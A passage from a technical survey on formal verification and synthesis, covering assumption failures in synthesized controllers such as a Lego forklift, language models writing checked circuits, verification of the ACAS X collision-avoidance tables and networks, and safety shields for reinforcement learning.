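An arbiter that meets the specification "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold" need not satisfy the guarantees once an assumption has failed. Bloem and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit may then behave arbitrarily. Choosing the assumptions is therefore as important as choosing the guarantees.

*Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models* (D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, 2010) describes a factory in which a robot arm moves two types of product between an oven, a drill and a press. The arm must use the tools in the right order, never have the drill and press running together, and keep finishing products of both types. At first no controller exists, because the model doesn't assume that raw products will keep arriving, and without them the arm cannot keep finishing products.

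If we assume that raw products of both types arrive infinitely often, the synthesizer finds a controller. However, the model is finite, so it reuses products, and a finished product has to leave the arm before it can come back as a raw one. An arm that does nothing therefore also satisfies the specification. It stops raw products from arriving infinitely often, which makes the assumption false and the implication true.

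D'Ippolito and colleagues call such controllers anomalous and give a test that rules them out. For every state of the environment model, they solve a second game that the controller wins only by making the assumptions fail. If there is no state from which the controller can win this game, no solution to the original problem is anomalous. Aminof and colleagues similarly require assumptions that the environment can satisfy whatever the agent does. In the factory, a better assumption is that whenever the arm puts a finished product on the out tray, a raw one eventually arrives, because the arm cannot make this assumption fail by staying idle.

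### The Lego forklift

An assumption can pass this test and still be false in the real world. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, found this when they ran synthesized controllers on a Lego forklift. The forklift had to keep moving cargo between stations without hitting obstacles, and to stop when someone pressed the emergency button. It had two distance sensors, a sensor that detected stations, and motors for its wheels and fork.

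Synthesis took little computing time. One version of the specification had 23 yes-or-no variables, and so about 8.4 million states, with six recurring assumptions and three recurring guarantees. For a problem of that size, the general bound of m·n·N² is about 10¹⁵ steps, but the synthesizer took only 0.2 seconds to determine that the specification was realizable and another 1.8 seconds to construct a controller with 3,412 states.

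An early version assumed that turning would clear the distance sensor at the next step. In a corner of the room, the robot turned through 90 degrees, faced another wall and stopped. Maoz and Ringert weakened the assumption so that turning would only eventually clear the sensor. The robot then turned once and waited for the obstacle to disappear. The final version assumes that the sensors clear eventually unless the robot stops or drives forward, so it no longer assumes that an obstacle will go away while the robot stands still.

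The forklift also made one of its specification's assumptions false, as the idle arm does. The specification assumed that driving forward would eventually take the robot out of a station, and that the station sensor would not change while the robot stood still. If the robot was still in the station one step after driving forward, it stopped forever. Because it never left the station, the first assumption failed and the robot no longer had to deliver anything. Maoz and Ringert found the cause because that controller had only 80 states and their tool linked each step to the part of the specification behind it. Later controllers were too large to inspect by hand.

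Faulty sensor readings did more damage, especially in a second version of the forklift, which read its sensors about 20 times a second while moving instead of pausing for two seconds after each action. Once, the robot wrongly detected a station and stopped to drop its cargo. The next reading showed no station, which violated the assumption that this reading does not change while the robot stands still, and the robot stayed stopped forever. Another time, an unsteady distance reading made the robot count one obstacle as several. The specification assumed at most two obstacles between stations, and once the robot had counted more, it kept driving forward without stopping for obstacles.

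This second failure is especially worrying because avoiding obstacles was first on the list of requirements. The synthesizer had guaranteed it only if the assumptions held, and a flickering sensor broke one of them. Maoz and Ringert mention work by Ehlers and Topcu on controllers that tolerate a limited number of such violations.

When a specification is unrealizable, the synthesizer can return a counter-strategy, a policy for the environment that defeats every controller. It serves the same purpose as a counterexample but can be much larger, because it needs a reply to everything the system might try. One counter-strategy for the forklift had 3,735 states, and the program meant to let Maoz and Ringert explore it failed to compile, so they traced the problem by reading text output. The environment had acknowledged a single lifting action twice in a row, and the second acknowledgment made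 the controller record that the cargo was gone. They repaired the specification by adding an assumption that rules out the second acknowledgment.

### Plans for actions with uncertain outcomes

Planning researchers solve the same kind of game when an action can have several outcomes. A strong plan is a policy that reaches its goal on every path. A strong-cyclic plan may loop, but the goal stays reachable from every state the plan can lead to. Rodriguez and colleagues showed that such a plan reaches its goal on all fair paths.

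To find a strong plan, a planner starts with the set of goal states and repeatedly adds any state that has an action whose outcomes all lie in the set. For the robot in the between-turns model, this gives the room states, "doorway, open" and "hall, open". A strong plan exists if the door starts open, but not if it starts closed, because the door may never open. In the mid-move model, no strong plan exists from the hall at all. The two-line policy is strong-cyclic in both models because it satisfies AG EF delivered.

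To find a strong-cyclic plan, a planner starts with all the states and removes those from which the goal can't be reached. It then removes any action that might lead to a removed state, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Suppose a collision in the mid-move model breaks the robot permanently. The planner first removes "doorway, closed", and then "doorway, open", because going on might lead to a collision. That leaves only waiting in the hall, so the planner removes the hall states too and reports that no plan exists. It would report this no matter how rarely the door closed during a move, because its model has no probabilities.

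The planner must also choose actions that can bring the robot closer to the goal. In the original mid-move model, waiting at an open door keeps the robot in the set of states the planner has found, from which it can still deliver, but a robot that always waits never delivers. At an open door, the planner therefore has the robot go through.

### Language models and a checker

Synthesis has spread more slowly than model checking. Tripakis describes an aircraft's electrical power system for which a designer needed about a week to write a controller by hand, not counting verification. Synthesis generated one from a specification of about 40 lines. Even so, Tripakis judged in 2019 that synthesis had not really caught on in practice, because the tools were impractical, debugging was poor, and nobody could write a complete specification of something like a whole processor.

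Since 2014, researchers have compared their synthesis tools in an annual competition called SYNTCOMP. The 2026 edition, hosted by the SYNT workshop, includes problems that start from a given circuit and problems that start from an LTL specification. A tool called Strix dominated the LTL realizability tracks for years, until SemML, a tool that uses machine learning (described in the paper *SemML*), overtook it. The two leading tools in 2025 were SemML and ltlsynt, which solved 1,295 and 1,297, respectively, of the 1,586 LTL problems from that year's competition.

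Language models have since done better on the same problems. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues had a language model write either a circuit that meets the specification or, if it classified the specification as unrealizable, a policy for the environment that proves this. A model checker tested each answer and returned any counterexample to the language model, which tried again.

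| Model | Solved at the first attempt | After one counterexample | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |

In an earlier study by Egolf and colleagues, GPT-5 had solved only 229. Schmitt and colleagues attribute the improvement to handling unrealizable specifications, writing circuits in a hardware language, returning counterexamples and giving the models more time to reason. The language model can make mistakes, but the checker rejects any circuit that does not meet the specification, so an accepted circuit is as reliable as one from a conventional synthesizer. If the language model runs out of attempts, however, it remains unknown whether a policy exists, which a complete algorithm always determines given enough time and memory.

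Schmitt and colleagues also asked the models for circuits that work for any number of clients, like the AMBA component of 2014. Both models produced candidates for 35 of 57 such problems, and Gemini reached 38 with further feedback. The checker could test these candidates only at particular sizes, so one that passes may still fail at an untested size.

Schmitt and colleagues then replaced the formal specifications of 57 fixed-size problems with descriptions in ordinary language. Gemini wrote a correct circuit for 31 of them directly, and for 30 when it first translated the description into temporal logic. The best conventional tools solved 19 of the same problems from the formal specifications. Schmitt and colleagues checked Gemini's circuits against formal specifications they already had. An engineer who starts from an ordinary description has no such specification, and if the language model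 translates a requirement wrongly, a circuit that meets the wrong requirement will still pass the check.

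## ACAS X: checking a computed collision-avoidance policy against every encounter

ACAS X, short for Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, warns pilots when another aircraft comes dangerously close and advises them how to avoid it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed it to replace TCAS, whose rules engineers wrote by hand. An optimization program computed ACAS X's policy and stored it as a table of scores. The program minimizes the average penalty over many possible encounters. Unlike the synthesizer that built the AMBA arbiter, it does not guarantee that a specification holds on every path. An advisory that does well on average can still cause a collision in a particular encounter, so researchers checked the finished table separately.

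*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains why the FAA wanted a computed policy. TCAS extends both flight paths as straight lines, assumes the pilot will respond after five seconds, and picks the direction, up or down, that gives more vertical separation. Many further rules handle special cases, and changing one can affect collision risk in ways that are hard to predict. As traffic grew, TCAS also issued more unnecessary alerts. The designers of ACAS X instead assign a penalty to each outcome they want to avoid, and recompute the policy table when they change the penalties.

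### Computing the table

The optimizer solves a Markov decision process. Engineers call the aircraft that carries the system the ownship and the other aircraft the intruder. For vertical advisories, a state consists of the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The model assumes that the intruder accelerates at random and that the pilot responds after a random delay. It heavily penalizes a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It applies a smaller penalty for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory, because frequent alerts distract pilots and erode their trust in the system.

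Dynamic programming fills in the table backwards, starting at time zero, where the optimizer already knows whether the aircraft are too close. For each earlier state s and advisory a, it computes

Q(s, a) = cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the minimum over the advisories a′. The best advisory in a state is the one with the lowest Q.

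Suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a near-collision and 10 for an advisory. If the probability of a near-collision is 2 percent with silence and 0.5 percent with "climb", the average penalty is 200 for silence and 10 + 50 = 60 for "climb", so the system advises a climb. If a near-collision is certain either way, the penalty is 10,000 for silence and 10,010 for "climb", so the system stays silent. Katz and colleagues show a region of such silence in a simplified version of the policy, just before a collision that no maneuver can prevent.

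In flight, ACAS X's sensors do not give the exact state, so the system averages the scores over the states consistent with their readings, interpolating between the table's grid points. It then adds penalties, called "online costs", for factors that the table leaves out, such as the danger of descending near the ground.

### Where an advisory is safe

A group led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University worked with the designers of ACAS X to check run 13, a development version for airliners. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015), they first worked out a safe region for each advisory, which is the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid a near-collision.

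When the pilot of an ownship in level flight receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second), the group's model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches that rate. The lowest compliant path therefore curves upwards for 3.1 seconds, gaining 39 feet, and then climbs in a straight line. Every other compliant path is on or above it.

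If the intruder is flying level at the same altitude, the ownship is 100 feet above it after 5.6 seconds. Until then, the aircraft must stay more than 500 feet apart horizontally. At a closing speed of 800 feet per second, the advisory is safe only if they start more than about 4,940 feet apart. In general, for a head-on encounter, the state is in the safe region for a climb advisory if, at every time t,

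|r − vt| > 500 or y(t) − h > 100,

where r is the starting horizontal distance, v the closing speed, h the intruder's height above the ownship's starting altitude, and y(t) the height of the lowest compliant path, all measured relative to the intruder's own vertical motion. A slow pilot makes the region smaller. During the reaction time, the model lets the aircraft accelerate in the wrong direction at up to a third of gravity.

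Jeannin and colleagues then proved the regions correct with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The theorem has the form

in a safe region → [flight] separated.

The square brackets mean "after every run", much as A in CTL means "on all paths". In each round of the program "flight", the system keeps its current advisory or issues another whose safe region contains the current state. The pilot then chooses any acceleration that complies with the advisory, and the aircraft move according to differential equations for any length of time. The number of rounds is unlimited.

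A finite-state model checker could not search this model, because positions, speeds and times vary continuously. People had to find the regions and guide the prover, and most of the work went into simplifying arithmetic with up to 18 variables. But the theorem covers infinitely many states and leaves quantities such as the pilot's delay as symbols, so the group could reuse it for later versions of the table. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou had earlier applied probabilistic model checking to a Markov decision process based on the ACAS X design. Their analysis could give the probability of an undesirable event, but it relied on many of the same assumptions as the optimizer, and they would have had to repeat it for every version.

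### 648 billion grid points

The group could check the table without exploring any future flight paths once the theorem was proved. At each grid point, a program looked up the table's advisory and tested whether the state was in that advisory's safe region. The grid has 101 distances, 187 closing speeds, 37 angles, 45 relative altitudes, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft and 33 states of the previous advisory. This makes 648,591,384,375 points in total.

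For a pilot who responds after three seconds, Jeannin and colleagues reported that 2.3 percent of the points, or 15.2 billion, were counterexamples, where the table's advisory was outside its safe region although another available advisory would have been safe. The other 97.7 percent were not all safe, because they include points where the group could not prove any advisory safe, for example because the aircraft were already too close.

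Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, counted the two kinds of point separately among about 196 billion points where no advisory was yet in force. With the same delay, 15.0 billion were counterexamples and another 11.6 billion had no provably safe advisory. The table's advisory was provably safe at the remaining 86 percent or so.

One counterexample from the 2015 comparison begins with the aircraft flying towards each other, 4,000 feet apart. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the ownship is climbing at the same rate. The table's advisory is "do not climb", and the pilot levels off at once. Working through the equations of motion gives these altitudes, measured in feet from the ownship's starting altitude:

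| Seconds | Horizontal distance | Intruder | Ownship without the advisory | Ownship with the advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| 6.2 | 2,880 | 889 | 311 | 155 |
| 12.0 | 1,840 | 600 | 600 | 155 |
| 19.4 | 500 | 228 | 972 | 155 |
| 22.2 | 0 | 89 | 1,111 | 155 |

Without the advisory, the aircraft pass through the same altitude while still 1,840 feet apart, and the ownship is over 1,000 feet higher when they meet. With it, the ownship levels off in the intruder's path, and they pass 67 feet apart. The group and the designers traced the problem mainly to poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the designers began improving that part. The ACAS X team had also found this kind of behavior in simulations.

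The near-collision happens only if ACAS X never corrects its first advisory, but it can issue a new one every second. When the group simulated encounters from the counterexamples, the full system resolved many of them by correcting the first advisory. So in 2016 they used a weaker condition, under which an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still prevent the near-collision. For a pilot who starts following the first advisory after three seconds and the second after five, this reduced the number of counterexamples from 15 billion to 278 million.

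These remaining cases are more worrying, because following the first advisory uses up the time in which the pilot could still escape. In one of them, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 feet above and descending faster. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. Seven seconds later, even the strongest available advisory to descend cannot keep the ownship clear, although an advisory to climb at the start would have.

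Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test of the table, but not a verification, because they checked only the grid points. Between grid points, interpolation can produce an advisory that is not the best one at any neighboring point. Suppose "climb" costs 0 at one point and 10 at the next, "descend" costs 10 and then 0, and "level off" costs 4 at both. Halfway between, "climb" and "descend" each cost 5, so "level off" has the lowest cost. The comparison also omitted the online costs; including them would have made the calculation several orders of magnitude larger.

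### Pilots who disobey and intruders who turn

The safe regions rest on several assumptions about people and aircraft:

- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed and does not have its own collision-avoidance system.
- The ownship does not turn, and the system knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly.
- The pilot complies within five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of gravity or more. For advisories that strengthen an earlier one, the figures are three seconds and a third of gravity.

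Jeannin and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time. But a pilot who sees another aircraft approaching is likely to maneuver, so the assumption is weakest in the encounters that matter most.

The assumption that pilots comply failed in 2002, when two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. The pilots of one followed an instruction from air traffic control that conflicted with their TCAS advisory. TCAS coordinates its advisories to send one aircraft up and the other down, so a crew that does the opposite can end up moving in the same direction as the aircraft it is trying to avoid. According to Katz and colleagues, procedures now give collision-avoidance advisories priority over controllers' instructions, and controllers must stop giving instructions about separation once they know a crew is responding to an advisory. These rules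 make the assumption more realistic, but a proof about the table does not cover a crew that breaks them.

In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) dropped the assumption that the intruder flies in a straight line. They modelled the encounter as a game between two players who decide independently. Like the attacker on a network, the intruder may make any move within fixed limits, so the model covers confused pilots as well as hostile ones.

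In one model, the intruder can accelerate up or down at any rate up to a limit c. The ownship's pilot must choose an acceleration first, and the intruder may then change its acceleration any number of times, because ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration. The pilot's winning strategy is to accelerate at the usual minimum plus c until the aircraft are separating at the advised rate, and then to keep accelerating at c. The intruder's maneuvers cannot cancel out the original minimum, so the old safe region still applies, provided everything is measured relative to the intruder.

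The ownship must be able to accelerate harder than the intruder, at half of gravity if the intruder can accelerate at a quarter. The new theorem guarantees only that some way of flying is safe in the game, whereas in the straight-line model every pilot who complied with a safe advisory was safe. A pilot who accelerates at only a quarter of gravity may gain no separation from an intruder that does the same.

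### Checking a network's outputs

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns. Its five horizontal advisories are a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and "clear of conflict", which requires no action. The tables for these advisories take up several gigabytes, too much for typical aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate an early version of the tables. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine ranges). Together, the networks are about a thousand times smaller than the tables, but they only approximate them.

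In 2017 researchers used a solver called Reluplex to check these early networks against ten desired properties. Each network has 300 neurons that output either zero or their input unchanged. If we fix which neurons output zero, the network is a linear function, but there are up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations to rule out. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) notes that the computation Reluplex needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. The networks became a standard test for such solvers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* still used them, with a limit of 116 seconds for each of 186 problems, some of which had originally taken days or never finished.

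One of the properties is that if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network will command a turn. This is an open-loop property, which concerns a single output for a given input. A policy that turned left one second and right the next would satisfy it every time, but the aircraft would still fly almost straight into the intruder. Finding out whether the aircraft collide requires closed-loop verification, which checks the networks together with the motion their commands produce.

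### Working backward from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the 45 networks avoid collisions over their full range of speeds. They made the problem finite by state quantization, which rounds the state before the networks receive it. Their first attempt used steps of 500 feet for position, 100 feet per second for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. States that round to the same values form a cell and lead to the same command, so running the network once gives the command for the whole cell, whatever the network's size or design.

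They then searched by backward reachability, starting from the unsafe states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart and at the same altitude. They divided these states into 1,267,200 pieces. For each piece and each possible last command, the algorithm computes exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier. It keeps only the cells in which the networks would have given that command, and repeats the step from those cells. If no cells are left, no encounter can end in that piece. If the algorithm reaches a cell where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

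The search found collisions in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed them with the original networks and no rounding, and the aircraft still collided. If a replay had been safe, they would have made the cells smaller and tried again, much as abstraction refinement removes a spurious counterexample.

In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow ownship. The networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. In another, the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks steer it back into a collision. In a third, the networks end by switching abruptly from a weak left turn to a strong right one. At that moment, the angle to the intruder passes 180 degrees and its value jumps from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

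Simulation could easily have missed some of these cases. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, simulating 1.5 million random encounters produced an average of 0.07 collisions. In 150 million of these encounters, no collision involved an ownship faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second. The usual safety measure for these systems compares the number of near-collisions with and without the system, so a policy can score well even if it causes some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

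Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flies straight. The collisions they found are stronger evidence against the networks because they happen even in these ideal conditions, but the same assumptions weaken any proof of safety. They proved safety in one case, for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and applies to the system with rounding, so an engineer who wanted the guarantee would have to build the rounding into the aircraft. They also checked for collisions only once per second of flight, although two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second.

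### Combining the proof with the network

With the safe regions from 2015, checking a neural network's outputs can be enough to prove the closed-loop system safe. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) checked whether the advisories from networks trained to give vertical advisories satisfy the theorem's conditions in every state of a safe region. If they do, the theorem guarantees that the aircraft's motion stays safe, with no time limit. The check covers continuous ranges of inputs, so it leaves no gaps between grid points.

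For an intruder in level flight, the networks passed when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend". They failed for the other six the group tested. In one failure, the pilot has been told to climb, and the network then commands a descent that leads to a near-collision six seconds later. For intruders that were climbing or descending, a partial search found failures even after those two advisories. As in earlier work, the group left out cases where the network issues no advisory, although the 2015 comparison had found that this can also be a mistake.

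More general methods for closed-loop verification have appeared since. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines a search forward from the starting states with one backward from the goal. *Closing the Loop* (2026) computes sets that contain every state the system can reach at each step, and accepts the controller if these sets avoid dangerous states and end up inside the goal. Its nine test problems include a car that must keep its distance when the car ahead brakes sharply. The method replaces the continuous motion in the original problems with a series of small time steps, so its guarantees, like Bak and Tran's proof, apply to the model at those steps.

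### What is known about the systems in use

The collisions that Bak and Tran found occurred in networks that imitate an early prototype, so they do not show that ACAS Xu itself is unsafe. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, state that the operational system relies on certified tables. They compared five of the 45 networks with such tables. The networks agreed with the tables 92 to 99 percent of the time when the table's output was "clear of conflict", but only 57 to 70 percent when it called for a turn. Not every disagreement is dangerous, since a weak turn may be as safe as a strong one, but an average over all states would hide how much less often the networks match the tables when a turn is called for.

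Boniol and colleagues propose to store the tables as binary decision diagrams instead, the same structure that made it possible to check Futurebus+. Each of the five tables has about 90 million states, and the diagrams reproduce every advisory exactly. Reordering the variables cut one diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. Christensen and colleagues keep a neural network but add a small table, called a safety net, that overrides the network wherever its output differs from the original table. They tested this on simplified open-source systems with state spaces up to 10,000 times smaller than those of the full ACAS X standards. Both methods guarantee that the compressed policy matches the original table, so any unsafe advisory in that table remains.

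For airliners, the comparison with the safe regions covered run 13, and the designers changed the system afterwards. The FAA has since issued a technical standard for equipment that runs ACAS Xa, the airliner version. According to Katz and colleagues, acceptance of such systems rests mainly on simulation and flight tests. The simulations used nine months of radar data from across much of the continental United States, and the flight tests of ACAS Xa included 279 scripted encounters and a nine-month trial in normal airspace. This evidence can show how often the system fails in traffic like that in the data, but it does not prove that it will work in every encounter. Regulators and researchers therefore keep monitoring the systems in service. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast the details each time they advise a maneuver, and analysts use these reports to look for problems that the tests missed.

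## Shields for reinforcement learning: blocking unsafe actions at run time

Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error. An agent tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and gradually shifts toward the actions that bring more reward. Engineers can check the finished policy, as researchers did with the ACAS X table and the networks that imitate it, but the agent may already have done damage while exploring, and the policy is often a neural network too large to verify.

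A shield addresses both problems, because it blocks or replaces unsafe actions during training as well as afterwards. An engineer can build one without a model of the agent, so the agent's network can be any size and can change after every training step without affecting the shield. The engineer does need a model of the surroundings, but it only has to include what matters for safety. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a delivery drone that must not hit buildings. Its shield can ignore the temperature and the drone's destination, although a policy for delivering parcels can't.

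### A shield for a water tank

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 liters flow in each second, and users draw between 0 and 1 liter per second. The agent opens and closes the valve and must learn to keep the heating bill low. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

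The first step translates these rules into an automaton, which follows a run second by second and enters an error state as soon as the run breaks a rule. In LTL, the rules for the water level are G (level > 0) and G (level < 100). The rule for closing the valve is

G ((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

and the rule for opening it is the mirror image.

In the second step, the engineer supplies an abstraction of the environment, also as an automaton. It lists the possible next levels for each current level. From 50 liters with the valve open, for example, the next level may be 50, 51 or 52. The abstraction has to include every change that can happen in the real tank.

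The third step combines the two automata into a game, which has 602 states here. The environment picks the next water level and the system picks the valve setting. A program computes the winning region as it did for the bus arbiter, by removing the states from which the environment can force an error. Finally, the shield allows an action only if every possible outcome lies in the winning region. Simple arithmetic gives the same limits:

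| Valve and level | Request | Worst case after three seconds | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed, 93 liters | open | 93 + 6 = 99 | allows it |
| closed, 94 liters | open | 94 + 6 = 100, overflow | blocks it |
| open, 4 liters | close | 4 − 3 = 1 | allows it |
| open, 3 liters | close | 3 − 3 = 0, dry | blocks it |

The limits of 93 and 4 come from looking ahead and are not stated in the specification. A device that intervened only at 99 liters would act too late, because the valve might have to stay open for another two seconds. At 94 liters, the shield blocks a request to open the valve because the abstraction allows an overflow, even though the tank would probably not overflow, since someone is likely to be using water. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the action might lead to a violation whatever the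 agent does next.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

Engineers can place the shield before or after the agent. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the agent chose and replaces it only if it is unsafe. Pre-shields suit learning algorithms that can be limited to certain actions, and several common algorithms have versions that allow this. Post-shields work with almost any agent, including one that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy.

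Correcting the agent complicates learning, because the reward that follows results from the shield's action. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to handle the rejected action. The agent can record a penalty for it, and so learn to avoid it without having an accident. Or the agent can record the replacement action's reward for it, in which case the agent may keep requesting the unsafe action indefinitely, which does no harm while the shield is there to replace it. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one, so the agent learns about several actions at once.

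They tested shields on five tasks. They plotted rewards rather than counting violations, so the results are mostly qualitative:

| Task | Safety rules | Violations | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot visits regions of a 9×9 grid in order | No crashes; no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | Only without a shield | Faster; an unshielded agent with large penalties never reached the top reward |
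| The same on a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes into walls or the opponent | Only without a shield | Only a shielded agent that ranked three actions, with no penalty for corrections, found the best path |
| Car drives clockwise around a block | No crashes into walls | Unshielded car still crashed at the end of training; shielded car never did | Faster |
| Submarine in the Atari game Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without rescued divers | None with a shield | No change |
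| Water tank | As above | Not reported | Both agents found the best policy, the shielded one much sooner |

The conditions were favorable because the abstractions of the grids were exact, and the Seaquest shield read the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the game's simulator, while the agent received only the screen image.

A shielded agent may never learn to avoid the dangers its shield protects it from. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Shielding improved performance during training in every case. But in most experiments, the final policies learned with a shield behaved less safely than those learned without one, even when the agent received a penalty for each blocked action. The researchers conclude that the shield has to stay on after training.

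### Allowing some risk

The water-tank shield treats an unlikely accident like a likely one. In many settings every action carries some risk, and a shield of that kind would have nothing left to allow. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore model the surroundings as a Markov decision process and compute, for each action a, the probability of a violation if the agent takes a and then acts as safely as possible. If that risk is r(a) and the lowest risk of any available action is r*, the shield allows a when

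δ · r(a) ≤ r*.

If the safest action carries a 1 percent risk and δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 2 percent. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. Because the threshold is relative, at least one action always passes. But if the safest action carries no risk, any δ above zero blocks every action that carries any risk.

They tested this on the game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze and ghosts chase the player. They first estimated how the ghosts move by watching them in small mazes. For one maze, the model needed for safety had about 10¹² states, while the full game had 10⁵⁰ because it also records which dots are left. The shield considered the next ten steps. These are averages over 300 training games:

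| Maze and ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Score without shield | Score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7, one ghost | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17×6, two ghosts | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17×10, three ghosts | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27×25, four ghosts | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

With three or four ghosts, ten steps are too few to keep the player from being surrounded. The shield still helps the player survive longer and collect more dots, so the score rises in the largest maze even though nobody wins there. In a second test, a forklift in a warehouse completed 16 percent of its training runs without a shield and 71 percent when a shield covered the eight crossings nearest the exit.

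Computing the shield for the largest maze took about six hours because the program had to evaluate every decision in advance. An online shield evaluates only the decisions that may come up soon. Könighofer and colleagues' version starts work as soon as the agent leaves one decision point, and computes the risk of each action at the next one for all the positions that other agents might have reached by then. It can therefore be used in large or changing environments, but the computation is not guaranteed to finish in time, so the agent must be able to wait.

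An online shield also checks only a fixed number of steps ahead. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates the problem with a robot that looks two squares ahead. It avoids one vat of acid but steps onto a conveyor belt that carries it into another.

### Why small risks add up

The water-tank shield guarantees that no violation ever occurs in any environment that fits the abstraction. A probabilistic shield of the kind just described guarantees only that the agent has a low-risk way to continue at each step, which it does not have to take.

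Koenighofer and colleagues give an example in which the risk must stay below 10 percent over four steps, and a policy meets this limit if it takes the risky action B at most once. The shield allows B at every step because the agent could take B now and play safe from then on. The agent may therefore take B all four times, and if each B carries a risk of 10 percent, the total risk is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. The shield could instead block B after the first use, but Koenighofer and colleagues object that this punishes the agent for a risk that did not materialize. Their objection has some force if the aim is to judge the agent's present situation, but not if someone has promised that the risk over the whole run will stay below 10 percent.

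Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that in some environments no shield, even one with memory, can both keep every policy within a risk limit and leave alone every policy that already meets it. In a version of their example, a coin toss sends the agent to room 1 or room 2. Each room offers a safe action and one that certainly causes an accident, and the limit is 50 percent. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always has an accident. When the agent in room 1 requests the dangerous action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in room 2, so it must either block a policy that meets the limit or risk allowing one that doesn't.

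The agent can supply the missing information by committing itself in advance. In the shield that Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) describe in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent has a budget y, which is the probability of a violation that it may still incur. With each action a, it also assigns a budget v(s′) to every possible next state, and the shield requires

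Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ≤ y.

The agent may not assign a state less risk than the lowest achievable from there. Before the coin toss, it can assign 100 percent to room 1 and 0 percent to room 2, which averages 50 percent. The shield then allows the dangerous action in room 1 and blocks it in room 2. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already proved that, when the probabilities are known, every memoryless policy under its shield stays within the limit for the whole run.

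### What the guarantee depends on

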